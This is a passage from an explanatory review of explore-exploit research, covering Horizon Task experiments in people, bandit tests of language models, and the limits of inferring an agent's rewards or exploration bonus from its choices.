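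Using a new machine each time doesn't fully solve this, because one machine can provide information about the next. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that all the machines succeed 70 percent of the time or that all succeed 30 percent of the time. For each machine, it can either play once or take 0.55. A success on the first machine raises its estimate for the next from 0.50 to 0.58. Playing the first machine gives up 0.05 in immediate expected value but gains an average of 0.015 on each later machine, so it is worthwhile if at least four more follow. To prevent this, the tester can draw each machine's success rate independently and tell the agent how the rates are drawn.

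**Random error.** An agent that sometimes chooses by mistake will pick the machine in the last round now and then, even if it has no taste for uncertainty. Suppose its probability of choosing the machine is

1 / (1 + exp((c − m)/σ)),

where c is the fixed payment, m is the indifference payment and σ is the amount of noise. With m = 0.50 and c = 0.60, the agent picks the machine 27 percent of the time if σ is 0.1 and 38 percent of the time if σ is 0.2. A tester who offered only 0.60 could mistake the extra noise for a stronger taste for the machine. Offering 0.40 as well would expose the mistake, because at that payment more noise makes the agent choose the machine less often.

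The tester therefore needs payments on both sides of the expected switching point, and should estimate m and σ separately at each horizon. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Random Exploration is Random* for the Horizon Task, where people's choices become more variable when more choices remain. The noise estimate also includes variation from any regular pattern that the formula leaves out, such as an effect of earlier games. Luo and colleagues checked for such patterns by training neural networks to predict the same choices. If a network could predict long-game choices as well as short-game ones, the extra variability in long games would not be random error.

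## What have tests on people and language models found?

Much of the evidence about why people explore comes from the Horizon Task, the gambling game in which a computer dictates the first few choices. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, where they analyzed the choices of 30 students who each played 320 short games.

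### More choices left, more exploration

Players chose between two slot machines. Each machine paid a whole number of points between 1 and 100, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 8. One machine's average was 40 or 60 points, and the other's was 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower. Players knew that one machine was better and that the averages stayed the same throughout a game. All earlier payoffs stayed on the screen.

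The computer dictated the first four choices, split two and two or one and three between the two machines. The player then made either one free choice or six, and Wilson and colleagues compared the first free choice in short and long games.

They summarized the choices with a formula. If the less familiar machine's average so far is d points below the other's, the chance that a player picks it is

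1 / (1 + exp((d − A)/σ)).

A is the fitted information bonus, and σ is the decision noise. The full formula also accounts for a habit of choosing left or right. When d equals A, the player is equally likely to choose either machine, so A is the number of points a player will typically give up to try the less familiar one.

Despite its name, this bonus also includes whatever an expected-value maximizer would give up in long games for information it can use.

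With six free choices, players picked the less familiar machine half the time even when it was 8 points behind. The bonus for the less familiar machine was smaller in games with one free choice, and 25 of the 30 players showed this difference. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) found the same difference among 46 players in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*. So people respond to how useful the information will be, as an expected-value maximizer would.

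### People compared with an optimal player

Wilson and colleagues also simulated an optimal player and fitted the same formula to its choices. Its bonus rose with the horizon too, but people's was larger.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. In a six-choice game, five choices follow the first. Suppose the player compares one machine with a fixed payment that is d points higher than the machine's average so far. If the player tries the machine once and then decides for good, it breaks even when

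d = 5 × E[max(X − d, 0)],

where X is the change in the player's estimate, with mean 0 and standard deviation v. The solution is d = 0.706v.

Under a flat prior, one more payoff changes the estimate by a typical amount v of 5.7 points for a machine seen once and 2.3 points for one seen three times. These values give a lower bound on each machine's premium. If one play instead revealed the machine's true average, v would rise to 8.0 and 4.6 points, respectively, which gives an upper bound.

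| Machine | Lowest possible premium | Highest possible premium |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Seen three times | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The two premiums can therefore differ by at most about 4 points. The index rule isn't exactly optimal in a game with a known last round, but it is usually close. Players who were still evenly split at 8 points gave up about twice as much as this calculation justifies.

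Part of the 8 points may come from a constant preference for the less familiar machine, which would also appear in one-choice games. Players may also have overestimated how much they would learn, or used a simple rule that leads to too much exploration in this game. The excess shows that people weren't optimal under these assumptions, but not which explanation is right.

### Less consistent choices in long games

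Players also became less predictable in long games. Decision noise was higher for 28 of the 30 players when they had six free choices than when they had one. Psychologists call this increase in noise random exploration and the increase in the information bonus directed exploration.

Random exploration is harder to reconcile with optimal play. A player who has tried each machine twice is equally uncertain about both, so the best first choice is the machine with the higher average so far, however many choices remain. An optimal player therefore has no decision noise at either horizon. Wilson and colleagues suggest that noise may be an easy substitute for a calculation that people can't do exactly, or may make up for a badly set information bonus.

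Warren and colleagues measured the noise at three horizons in 22 people. Each person played once on a placebo and once on atomoxetine, a drug that raises levels of the brain chemical norepinephrine. The table gives their estimates for games in which the player had seen each machine twice. The percentages come from putting these estimates into the choice formula for a machine whose average so far is 8 points behind.

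| Free choices | Noise with placebo | Chance of choosing the worse-looking machine | Noise with drug | Chance of choosing the worse-looking machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.16 | 13% | 4.39 | 14% |
| 6 | 6.37 | 22% | 7.18 | 25% |
| 11 | 9.56 | 30% | 7.12 | 25% |

A typical player who had taken a placebo and had eleven choices left would use the first on the machine that looked 8 points worse almost a third of the time, although the better-looking machine would have been just as informative.

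Choices alone don't show where this noise comes from, so Feng and colleagues also analyzed response times. They used a model in which a player gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, β. The evidence drifts toward the better-looking machine at a rate μ, with random fluctuations. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1, the chance of choosing the better-looking machine is 1/(1 + exp(−2βμ)). This depends only on the product of β and μ, so halving either one has the same effect on choices.

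Response times separate the two. The average decision time in this model is (β/μ) × tanh(βμ).

| Threshold β | Drift μ | Chooses better-looking machine | Decision time (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

Players choose much faster when they settle for less evidence, and more slowly when their evidence is weaker. Feng and colleagues found that both the threshold (how much evidence a player needs before choosing) and the strength of the evidence changed in long games, but that weaker evidence had by far the larger effect. Weaker evidence here means that the difference in payoffs had less influence on the decision. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports that older adults explore less at random, and attributes this to the threshold.

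Neither result shows that players added the noise on purpose. Long-game choices would be noisier if players paid less attention to the payoffs, and they might do that either to explore or because a mistake on one of six choices seems less serious than a mistake on the only choice.

### Changing the bonus without changing the noise

If the information bonus and the noise come from different processes, we should be able to change one without changing the other. In Warren's experiment, the drug atomoxetine reduced the increase in noise from short games to longer ones but had no measurable effect on the information bonus. Warren and colleagues had expected the drug to increase random exploration. They suggest that tiredness may explain the result, since players began the task about three hours into the session, or that the drug may have affected short bursts of norepinephrine instead of its background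 level.

Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) found the opposite pattern in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*. Just before people played the Horizon Task, they used 40 seconds of magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in a region at the front of the brain. In a comparison session at least five days earlier or later, they aimed the pulses at the top of the head. After they excluded people who performed at chance level, 25 people had complete data from both sessions.

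Stimulating the frontal region lowered the information bonus in six-choice games by about 4.8 points but did not noticeably change the noise. The difference in bonus between long and short games fell by about 3.1 points, and Zajkowski and colleagues estimated a 94 percent probability that this decrease was real. The pulses can also affect neighboring and connected regions, so the experiment doesn't prove that this region alone was responsible.

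Their analysis also shows that optimism can easily be mistaken for a preference for information. In this version of the task, earlier payoffs disappeared from the screen, and players' estimates relied partly on what they had expected before the game. Suppose this initial expectation makes up 30 percent of a player's estimate for a machine after one payoff and 10 percent after three. Raising the expectation by 10 points then adds 3 points to the estimate for a machine seen once and 1 point for a machine seen three times. In the fitted formula, the 2-point difference looks like an increase in the player's information bonus.

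Zajkowski and colleagues found this trade-off in their own estimates, so they couldn't say with confidence whether the stimulation affected the bonus in one-choice games. But an optimistic starting guess raises the apparent bonus by about the same amount in short and long games, so subtracting one bonus from the other removes most of the guess's effect. In their data, the change in this difference was unrelated to the change in the starting guess.

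In a larger set of 277 players, Zajkowski and colleagues found that people who did more of one kind of exploration tended to do more of the other, with a modest correlation of 0.29. The researchers suggest that a common drive may set the level of both.

### Impatience and attitudes to the unknown

An expected-value maximizer that cares less about later reward should explore less in long games but no differently in one-choice games. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* tested this with 82 students. They played the Horizon Task and answered 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $55 today or $75 in 61 days. One in four received real money based on one of their answers.

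More impatient students showed less directed exploration, with a correlation of −0.30. However, the correlation came from games other than the ones where the theory predicts it.

| Correlation with impatience | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the less familiar machine, one choice left | None | 0.35 |
| Choosing the less familiar machine, six choices left | Negative | −0.01 |
| Increase from one choice to six | Negative | −0.30 |

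Impatient students chose the less familiar machine more often than patient students in short games, where they couldn't use what they learned, and equally often in long games, where they could. This may be because impatient people also like risk. Liking risk would make them explore more in both kinds of game, while impatience would make them explore less in long games. The experiment didn't separately measure risk attitude, so it couldn't test this explanation.

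The prediction itself is also doubtful, because the average student in this sample discounted money at about 3 percent per day, while a six-choice game takes seconds. At that rate, a ten-second delay reduces the value of a reward by less than a thousandth of a percent, which is far too little to affect exploration. The questionnaire is relevant only if people who are impatient over weeks are also impatient over seconds.

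The same data show that directed exploration can be small in an ordinary sample. Students chose the less familiar machine 51.5 percent of the time with one choice left and 54.9 percent of the time with six, an increase that was not statistically significant. Only 47 of the 82 students showed any increase. The average in one-choice games was close to an even split, which suggests no strong general preference for the unfamiliar machine, but individual students ranged from 19 to 84 percent. Some of this spread is chance, and some probably reflects differences in how people feel about unknown odds.

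In *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020) gave the task to 108 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 33 healthy volunteers. As a group, the patients showed less directed exploration than the volunteers, but about the same amount of random exploration. Among the patients, 79 percent explored only slightly less than the volunteers. The other 21 percent almost never chose the less familiar machine, even when it was clearly better.

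An expected-value maximizer with reasonable beliefs would not behave like these patients at any horizon. Waltz and colleagues describe the pattern as extreme ambiguity aversion, a strong dislike of unknown odds. A very pessimistic starting guess could produce similar choices, since it would lower the estimate for the machine with the least evidence. The difference affects what might help such a patient, because more experience should correct a mistaken guess but might not change a dislike.

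### Choosing the deck with no history

Cogliati Dezza and colleagues used a card game that didn't vary the horizon. On the first free choice, players chose the unseen deck 68 percent of the time, the familiar deck with the best average 23 percent, and another familiar deck 9 percent.

The preference was stronger when the decks gave fewer points. Players chose the unseen deck 80 percent of the time in games where the decks averaged 30 points, and 56 percent of the time in games where they averaged 50. Players' expectations about payoffs could explain some of this difference. Suppose a player has learned that decks average about 40 points across games, and guesses 40 for an unseen one. Trying the unseen deck then lowers the expected immediate payoff by 10 points in a 50-point game but raises it by 10 in a 30-point game, where the player would have reason to try it even without valuing information.

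Many players still chose the unseen deck in rich games, which suggests that something else mattered too, perhaps planning, since players often had six free choices, or a taste for novelty. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues checked for a general preference for uncertainty by comparing a deck seen twice with one seen four times, and found no significant difference. But a player planning ahead would also have some reason to favor the deck seen twice, so this result doesn't clearly support either explanation of why people explored.

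### Paying for information with no use

Bennett and colleagues tested this more directly by letting lottery players pay to learn the outcome early when no later choice depended on it. Across two experiments with eighty people, participants were willing to give up a considerable amount of money to learn the outcome sooner. The highest price was a quarter of what the lottery was worth on average. A model in which people dislike staying uncertain for a long time explained the choices well.

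This is strong evidence that people sometimes value information beyond its effect on reward, but it doesn't show that the same taste explains exploration in the Horizon Task. Someone who hates waiting for the result of a single lottery draw might have no particular interest in learning an unfamiliar slot machine's average payout.

The 61-image search by Modirshanechi and colleagues is closer to exploration. Players kept returning to the region of random images, although it contained no rewards. A model of novelty seeking fit their visits better than a model of information-gain seeking. Players were also more distracted when they had more reason to hope for a better goal elsewhere, so both the hope of reward and the attraction of novelty seem to have influenced their behavior.

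### Language models

Language models can play bandit games through text. A program describes the options and their earlier payoffs, and the model names its next choice. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, gave the Horizon Task to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 did better than people overall but showed no sign of directed exploration.

A player can score well without exploring because the four dictated choices already provide most of the useful information. Suppose a player always picks the machine with the higher average so far. If the player has seen each machine twice, the difference between the observed averages has a standard deviation of 8 points around the true difference.

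| True difference between the machines | Chance that the better machine looks better |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 12 | 93% |
| 20 | 99% |
| 30 | Almost 100% |

If the five differences are equally common, this player picks the better machine 89 percent of the time on its first free choice. A human player who explores at random will often do worse. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model explores, and even weaker evidence of why. Binz and Schulz varied the horizon, so their result does provide some evidence of why. GPT-3 did not give information more weight when it could use that information in later choices.

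Failing to explore loses more reward in longer games where the player makes every choice. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama 2. Their harder game gave the model 100 rounds to choose among five options, one of which succeeded 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. They compared the models with UCB rules, Thompson sampling and a greedy player that always takes the option with the best record.

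Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt tested explored satisfactorily. It paired GPT-4 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave a summary of past results for each option instead of a full list. In most other combinations, the model often abandoned the best option early and never returned to it. A Bayes-optimal player can also do this after bad luck, so a single run is weak evidence of poor exploration, but comparison with the other rules shows that the models did it too often.

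Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models tended to settle on the best option they had found so far, leaving others untried. They could often describe a sensible exploration rule but failed to follow it. Making the models try every option once at the start improved their results considerably, which suggests they were better at using information than at collecting it. Further training on the models' own reasoning, with rewards for good outcomes, made them explore more.

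Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found that reasoning before answering brought language models' directed and random exploration close to human levels in a simple game with fixed payoffs. When the payoffs changed over time, the models were worse than people at directing their exploration, even in some cases where they earned about as much.

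These three studies measure the amount of exploration, but they don't compare the same model's choices in short and long games after it has seen the same evidence. They therefore can't show whether a model explores because it is planning ahead or because it has a fixed habit of trying uncertain options. A model that explores too little may be short-sighted or planning badly. One that explores as much as people do may have planned to use what it learns, or may have copied a pattern from its training text.

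A model may pass a test that varies the horizon by copying human behavior. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, played the Horizon Task about as well as people and showed a similar amount of directed exploration. But it was trained to predict people's choices, not to earn points, and a perfect imitator would also copy any tendency people have to explore more than is optimal.

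The names of the options in a text-based game can also give a model information that the tester didn't intend. If the options are two well-known brands, for example, the model may start with different expectations about them. An option with an attractive name could then seem to carry an information bonus in every game, as an optimistic starting guess did in Zajkowski's analysis. A tester can guard against this by using neutral labels and swapping them between games.

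The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may explore differently. The Horizon Task is easy to repeat with newer models because the horizon is a single number in the prompt. The tester can also state in the prompt that the results will stay hidden until the game is over, and check whether the model still gives up points to try the less familiar machine.

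## How much can behavior alone settle?

Zajkowski and colleagues found that an optimistic starting guess could be mistaken for an information bonus in data from people, who forget payoffs and choose inconsistently. An observer can make the same mistake even after seeing every choice of an agent that never errs.

### Hope or a bonus

Suppose two agents can each play the unknown machine or take 0.55, and both plan ahead perfectly. The hopeful agent, the optimist from the earlier tests, has no bonus and a prior that already counts one success. The bonus agent starts with a flat prior and gets an extra 0.1 each time it plays the machine. The table gives each agent's indifference payment in every situation that can arise in games of up to three rounds.

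| Rounds left | Results so far | Hopeful agent | Bonus agent | Choice of both at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.723 | 0.691 | Machine |
| 2 | None | 0.700 | 0.656 | Machine |
| 2 | 1 success | 0.771 | 0.800 | Machine |
| 2 | 1 failure | 0.533 | 0.475 | Payment |
| 1 | None | 0.667 | 0.600 | Machine |
| 1 | 1 success | 0.750 | 0.767 | Machine |
| 1 | 1 failure | 0.500 | 0.433 | Payment |
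| 1 | 2 successes | 0.800 | 0.850 | Machine |
| 1 | 1 success, 1 failure | 0.600 | 0.600 | Machine |

The two agents always make the same choices. An expected-value maximizer with a flat prior would take the payment in a one-round game, so an observer can tell that these two are different, but not whether the cause is hope or a bonus. More games of this kind don't help. An observer who initially thinks hope is three times as likely as a bonus will still think so after a thousand games.

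A four-round game can separate the hopeful agent from the bonus agent. If the first try fails, the hopeful agent's indifference payment is 0.556, so it tries again, while the bonus agent's is 0.500, so it leaves. But the hopeful agent expects to gain only 0.01 in total from trying again, so a little randomness in its choices would hide the difference.

More evidence about the machine is better for telling the two agents apart, because it reduces the hopeful agent's optimism but doesn't change the other agent's constant bonus. After four successes and four failures, with one round left, the hopeful agent values the machine at 0.545 and takes the payment, while the bonus agent values it at 0.600 and plays.

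This test fails if the bonus can shrink too. Suppose an agent with a flat prior has tried the machine n times and seen f failures, and its bonus for one more try is

(f + 1) / ((n + 2)(n + 3)).

This bonus exactly equals the difference between the two agents' estimates of the success rate, so in the last round the agent with it makes the same choice as the hopeful agent at every payment and after any results. With two rounds left and an untried machine, the indifference payment is 0.694 for the agent with the bonus and 0.700 for the hopeful agent. The payments differ because the hopeful agent expects its first try to succeed two times in three, while the other expects success half the time. A tester could separate them more easily with a machine that pays on failures.

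### Patience as another unknown

If the observer doesn't know how much the agent discounts later reward, more explanations fit the same choice. In an endless game, the three agents below would all start on the untried machine if the alternative paid anything up to 0.87.

| Agent | Untried | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | Untried, one round left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: γ = 0.99, flat prior, no bonus | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 | 0.500 |
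| Bonus of 0.167: γ = 0.9, flat prior | 0.870 | 0.667 | 0.546 | 0.667 |
| Hopeful: γ = 0.9, as if 3 successes seen, no bonus | 0.872 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.800 |

With a payment of 0.55, all three agents continue after one failure. After two, only the agent that likes uncertainty, the one with the bonus, leaves. An observer who took persistence as a sign of a taste for uncertainty would therefore pick the wrong agent.

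A one-round game separates all three, but an observer who can't set the number of rounds has to estimate patience along with everything else. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) use Bayes' rule to estimate several unknowns together. They start with probabilities for the agent's possible reward functions and for how consistently it chooses, and update both from its actions. They note that the observer can estimate the discount factor, which measures patience, in the same way. The result is a probability for each combination of the unknowns. If two combinations predict the same choices, their relative probability still depends entirely on the observer's starting probabilities.

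### A bonus that leaves no trace

In these examples, some further observation would distinguish the agents, but no choice can reveal a potential-based bonus, because later deductions always cancel it. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the first trial of the machine added 0.09 to the agent's reward and every later round subtracted 0.01, for a discounted total of zero. If two agents share a prior and plan perfectly, one with this bonus makes the same choices as one without it, at every payment and after every result.

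If an objective counts as distorted only when it leads to different choices, this agent's objective isn't distorted. The bonus is then like adding 5 to every reward in an endless game, which changes the agent's total but not its ranking of plans. Saying that the agent "really" values information wouldn't help predict what it does.

The claim could still be used to predict what would happen if something else changed. If a designer kept the same bonus but raised the agent's discount factor to 0.99, the later penalties would add up to 0.99 instead of 0.09, and the first trial would carry a net penalty of 0.90. If instead the game ended after one round and nobody took the bonus back, the agent would value the machine at 0.59 and turn down 0.55. In both cases the bonus no longer has the potential-based form for the problem the agent faces. A designer who plans to modify the agent therefore has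 reason to know about the bonus, even though it currently changes nothing.

The equivalence also fails for an agent that learns from its rewards in a simpler way. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, built a small decision problem with four reward functions that differ only by potential-based bonuses. An agent that had finished learning behaved identically under all four, so an observer could not tell which one it had. They then simulated an agent that started with no knowledge, kept a running average of the rewards that followed each action, and usually chose the action with the higher average. For the version that did so more consistently, an observer who knew the learning rule was almost certain of the reward function after 500 runs.

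This can happen with the unknown machine. Suppose such a learner tries the machine once, fails, and then takes the payment once. Without the bonus, its averages are 0 for the machine and 0.55 for the payment. With the bonus, they are 0.09 and 0.54. If it chooses the machine with probability 1/(1 + exp(5d)), where d is the payment's average minus the machine's, it tries the machine again 6 percent of the time without the bonus and 9.5 percent with it. The learner wrongly treats the bonus as evidence about what the machine pays. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't, because, as Lidayan and colleagues point out, it knows the bonus function from the start and so learns nothing from the bonus.

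### Inferring reward from an agent that is still learning

Most methods for inferring a reward function from behavior assume that the agent already acts almost optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer while the agent is still learning. The observer sees the agent's actions but not its rewards, and must guess the agent's reward function in every round.

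The first assumption is only that the agent's average regret vanishes. Its regret after T rounds is the reward it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward it earned. If regret is at most f(T), and f(T)/T goes to zero, the agent eventually loses almost nothing per round on average.

In a problem with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can do almost as well as the agent by copying it. In each round, the observer guesses that the agent's last action is worth 1 and every other action 0, so the best action under its guess is the one the agent just took. The observer's error is at most 1 in the first round, and in each later round it equals the agent's loss in the round before. The total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) bounds the agent's total loss over T rounds. If f(T) is √T, this is 101 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round.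 With several states, the observer copies the agent's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

This error measures only whether acting on the guess leads to a good action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can't in general recover how much each action is worth. Their proof uses an agent that always takes the same action. With two actions, this agent has zero regret whether the rewards are 1 for its action and 0 for the other, or 1/2 for both. These two reward functions are 0.71 apart, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. The agent's behavior never changes, so watching it for longer doesn't lower that minimum.

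Long-run choices reveal a constant bonus only if it exceeds the difference in real reward between the options, so an observer can detect a small bonus only when the options are almost equally good.

A bonus is also hard to detect when the options are almost equal. If a machine succeeds half the time and the alternative gives a reward of 0.51, even a bonus of 0.02 for playing the machine changes which option is better. But an agent with no bonus that wrongly played the machine every round would lose only 0.01 per round. Its regret would stay below √T for 10,000 rounds, so until then the assumption of low regret wouldn't rule out a slow learner.

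This method may fail to detect a bonus that fades. An agent's regret in real reward is at most its regret on the sum of reward and bonus, plus the total bonus it collected. If its average regret on the sum vanishes and the total bonus grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average regret in real reward vanishes too. The agent then fits the description of an ordinary learner, even if the bonus made it explore far too much early on.

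The guarantees from Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume no discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal player can permanently abandon the better machine, so its average regret may not fall to zero. They leave open whether their results hold for noisy rewards. The copying argument probably does, since it uses only the agent's total shortfall, which one could measure in expected payoffs.

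### Mistakes as evidence

An observer can learn more from an agent that makes informative mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner that picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward), where β measures how consistently the learner favors actions with higher estimates. As the learner's estimates approach the truth, the observer can work out the differences in reward from how often the learner picks each action. If the learner improves fast enough, the observer's average error goes to zero.

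An observer could use how often the agent chooses each option to detect a bonus too small to change which option is best. Suppose the agent follows a softmax choice rule with β = 10 and knows that the machine succeeds half the time. It plays the machine instead of taking a sure payment of 0.55 in 38 percent of rounds without a bonus and in 45 percent with a bonus of 0.03. With about 180 choices, that difference would be twice the standard error. But the observer has to know β, because an agent with β = 4 and no bonus also plays the machine 45 percent of the time. Raising the sure payment to 0.65 would distinguish the two agents, because the one with β = 10 and the bonus would play the machine 23 percent of the time and the one with β = 4 and no bonus would play it 35 percent of the time.

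Giles and Chan give an example in which only a change in behavior reveals an agent's preference. Two actions each lead to an apple or a banana with equal probability. An agent that knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices don't show which fruit it likes. A learner that doesn't know the odds tends to repeat an action after getting the fruit it likes and to switch after getting the other.

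The observer has to model this learning. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan's observer watched 181 runs of a learner. When it treated the learner as an agent with fixed behavior, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4 percent. Modeling the learning but getting some details of the learning rule somewhat wrong did much less harm. In one case, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent over most of the range of wrong settings.

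### What the timing of exploration reveals

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, use an agent's exploration as evidence about the rewards of its arms. One algorithm they study tries all its arms in turn and drops an arm once its average reward trails the best by 2√(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of tries per arm so far. An observer who knows this rule can estimate the difference in average reward from when the agent drops the arm. With 10,000 rounds, an arm dropped after 400 tries is about 0.43 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,600 tries is about 0.21 worse.

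This works only if the agent's exploration responds to what it finds. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that picks arms at random for a set period, say 10,000 rounds out of a million, and then commits to the one with the best average. The agent's final choice suggests which arm is best, but its actions don't show how much better that arm is.

The method also assumes that the observer knows how much weight the agent gives to uncertainty. If the margin were half as large, an arm dropped after 400 tries would be only about 0.21 worse. Guo and colleagues note that an observer who doesn't know the size of the margin can recover only relative differences, such as one arm being twice as far behind as another. Someone trying to detect a bonus doesn't know the weight on uncertainty. A tester who built the machines knows the true difference, so they could reverse the calculation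 and estimate the margin from when the agent drops the arm. That would show how strongly the agent responds to uncertainty, but not whether it does so for the sake of reward.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards. They study learners that choose each option with probability proportional to some measure of its promise, as Thompson sampling does. Suppose a Thompson sampler's beliefs about a machine's average payout are roughly normal, with a mean 0.05 below the fixed payment and a standard deviation of 0.1. It then picks the machine 31 percent of the time, and an observer who knows the standard deviation can calculate the 0.05 gap from that frequency.

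But a sampler that believes the machine is 0.10 worse, and adds a bonus of 0.05 to it, also picks it 31 percent of the time. An observer can work out only the sum of the belief and the bonus from that rate. To separate them, the observer would have to know what the sampler believes, for example by controlling the results it sees.

The agent must also still be exploring. An agent that believes the machine is 0.3 worse picks it about once in 740 rounds, and one that believes it is 0.4 worse picks it about once in 32,000. A thousand choices would rarely distinguish the two. A single choice isn't enough to estimate a probability, either. To estimate the learner's probabilities in one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues had it update its beliefs only once every 500 to 2,000 choices and used the choices in between, but most agents learn faster than that.

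### An agent that plans badly

An agent may also explore too much because it uses a crude rule, without any hope or bonus. A UCB rule does not account for how many rounds are left. Suppose an agent using the version by Guo and colleagues has tried a machine 100 times in a game of 1,000 rounds and seen 40 successes. The rule adds a margin of 0.37 to the success rate of 0.40, so the agent scores the machine at 0.77 and picks it over a payment of 0.55, even in the last round.

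This agent fails the one-round test just as an agent with a bonus does, and it would also play the machine if the tester hid the results. Its margin is part of a shortcut for earning reward, but its choices in the game don't show that.

The tester could offer to hand over the choices to a planner that maximizes expected payoff. Suppose the agent faces a hundred new machines for one round each and would play all of them, for an expected 50. The planner would take the payment each time, for 55, and charge 2, leaving 53. An agent whose only objective was reward, and that understood the offer, would accept. An agent with a bonus of 0.1 per machine would refuse, because it values its own play at 60. Accepting therefore suggests that any bonus is smaller than 0.03. A refusal is weaker evidence, since a limited agent might not understand the offer or trust the planner.

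Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. They show that any behavior fits any reward function if the planner can be anything. An agent that plays unknown machines in the last round may like uncertainty and plan well, or it may dislike uncertainty and reliably do the opposite of what it wants. Watching it in more situations doesn't help, because both explanations can account for whatever it does there.

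Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation of behavior by picking the simplest, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is a planner that ignores reward and produces the observed behavior. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, together with a planner that looks only one step ahead. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite and plans to fail at getting it, adds almost no complexity. This part of their argument is less formal because, as they acknowledge, simplicity depends on the language used to describe the planner.

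The result limits a tester less if they consider only a few kinds of agent, such as agents that follow a UCB rule and perfect planners with various priors and bonuses. Many of these make different choices in some game, so the tester can tell them apart. But the tester has to justify the list with something other than the agent's choices, and the verdict may be wrong if the list omits the kind of agent being tested.

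### What more control would add

A tester who controls the agent's experience can rule out some explanations in advance. An agent that has seen the results of a thousand machines, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, has little reason to expect the next one to be unusually good. If it still gives up expected winnings to try a new machine in a one-round game, a bonus or a crude rule becomes a more likely explanation. This test is easier to run on artificial agents because a designer can choose the machines they train on. The designer still has to check that the agent learned the right expectations, for example by asking it to predict results when nothing depends on its choice.

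If the agent knows and believes the horizon, its patience can't explain its choice in the last round, because the discount factor has no effect when one round is left. That choice still doesn't show whether the agent is using a bonus or a UCB margin.

A record of an agent's training can provide evidence that its final behavior does not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) considers an observer who sees sample runs and the parameters that determine the learner's behavior after each update, then looks for a reward function that explains the changes. Two agents that end up behaving identically may have learned differently, and those differences can show what the training rewarded. In the two-armed bandit experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, the potential-based bonus sped up learning, so a record of training could reveal the bonus even though the trained agents'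 choices would not.

The training record could also help distinguish a crude rule from a bonus. If an agent plays unknown machines in the last round and its training reward included a bonus for doing so, the bonus is the most likely cause. If the training rewarded only payoffs, the agent more likely learned a shortcut that works in long games and fails in short ones. Further training on one-round games, with payoffs as the only reward, should then make the habit fade, although a learned preference for uncertainty might fade too.
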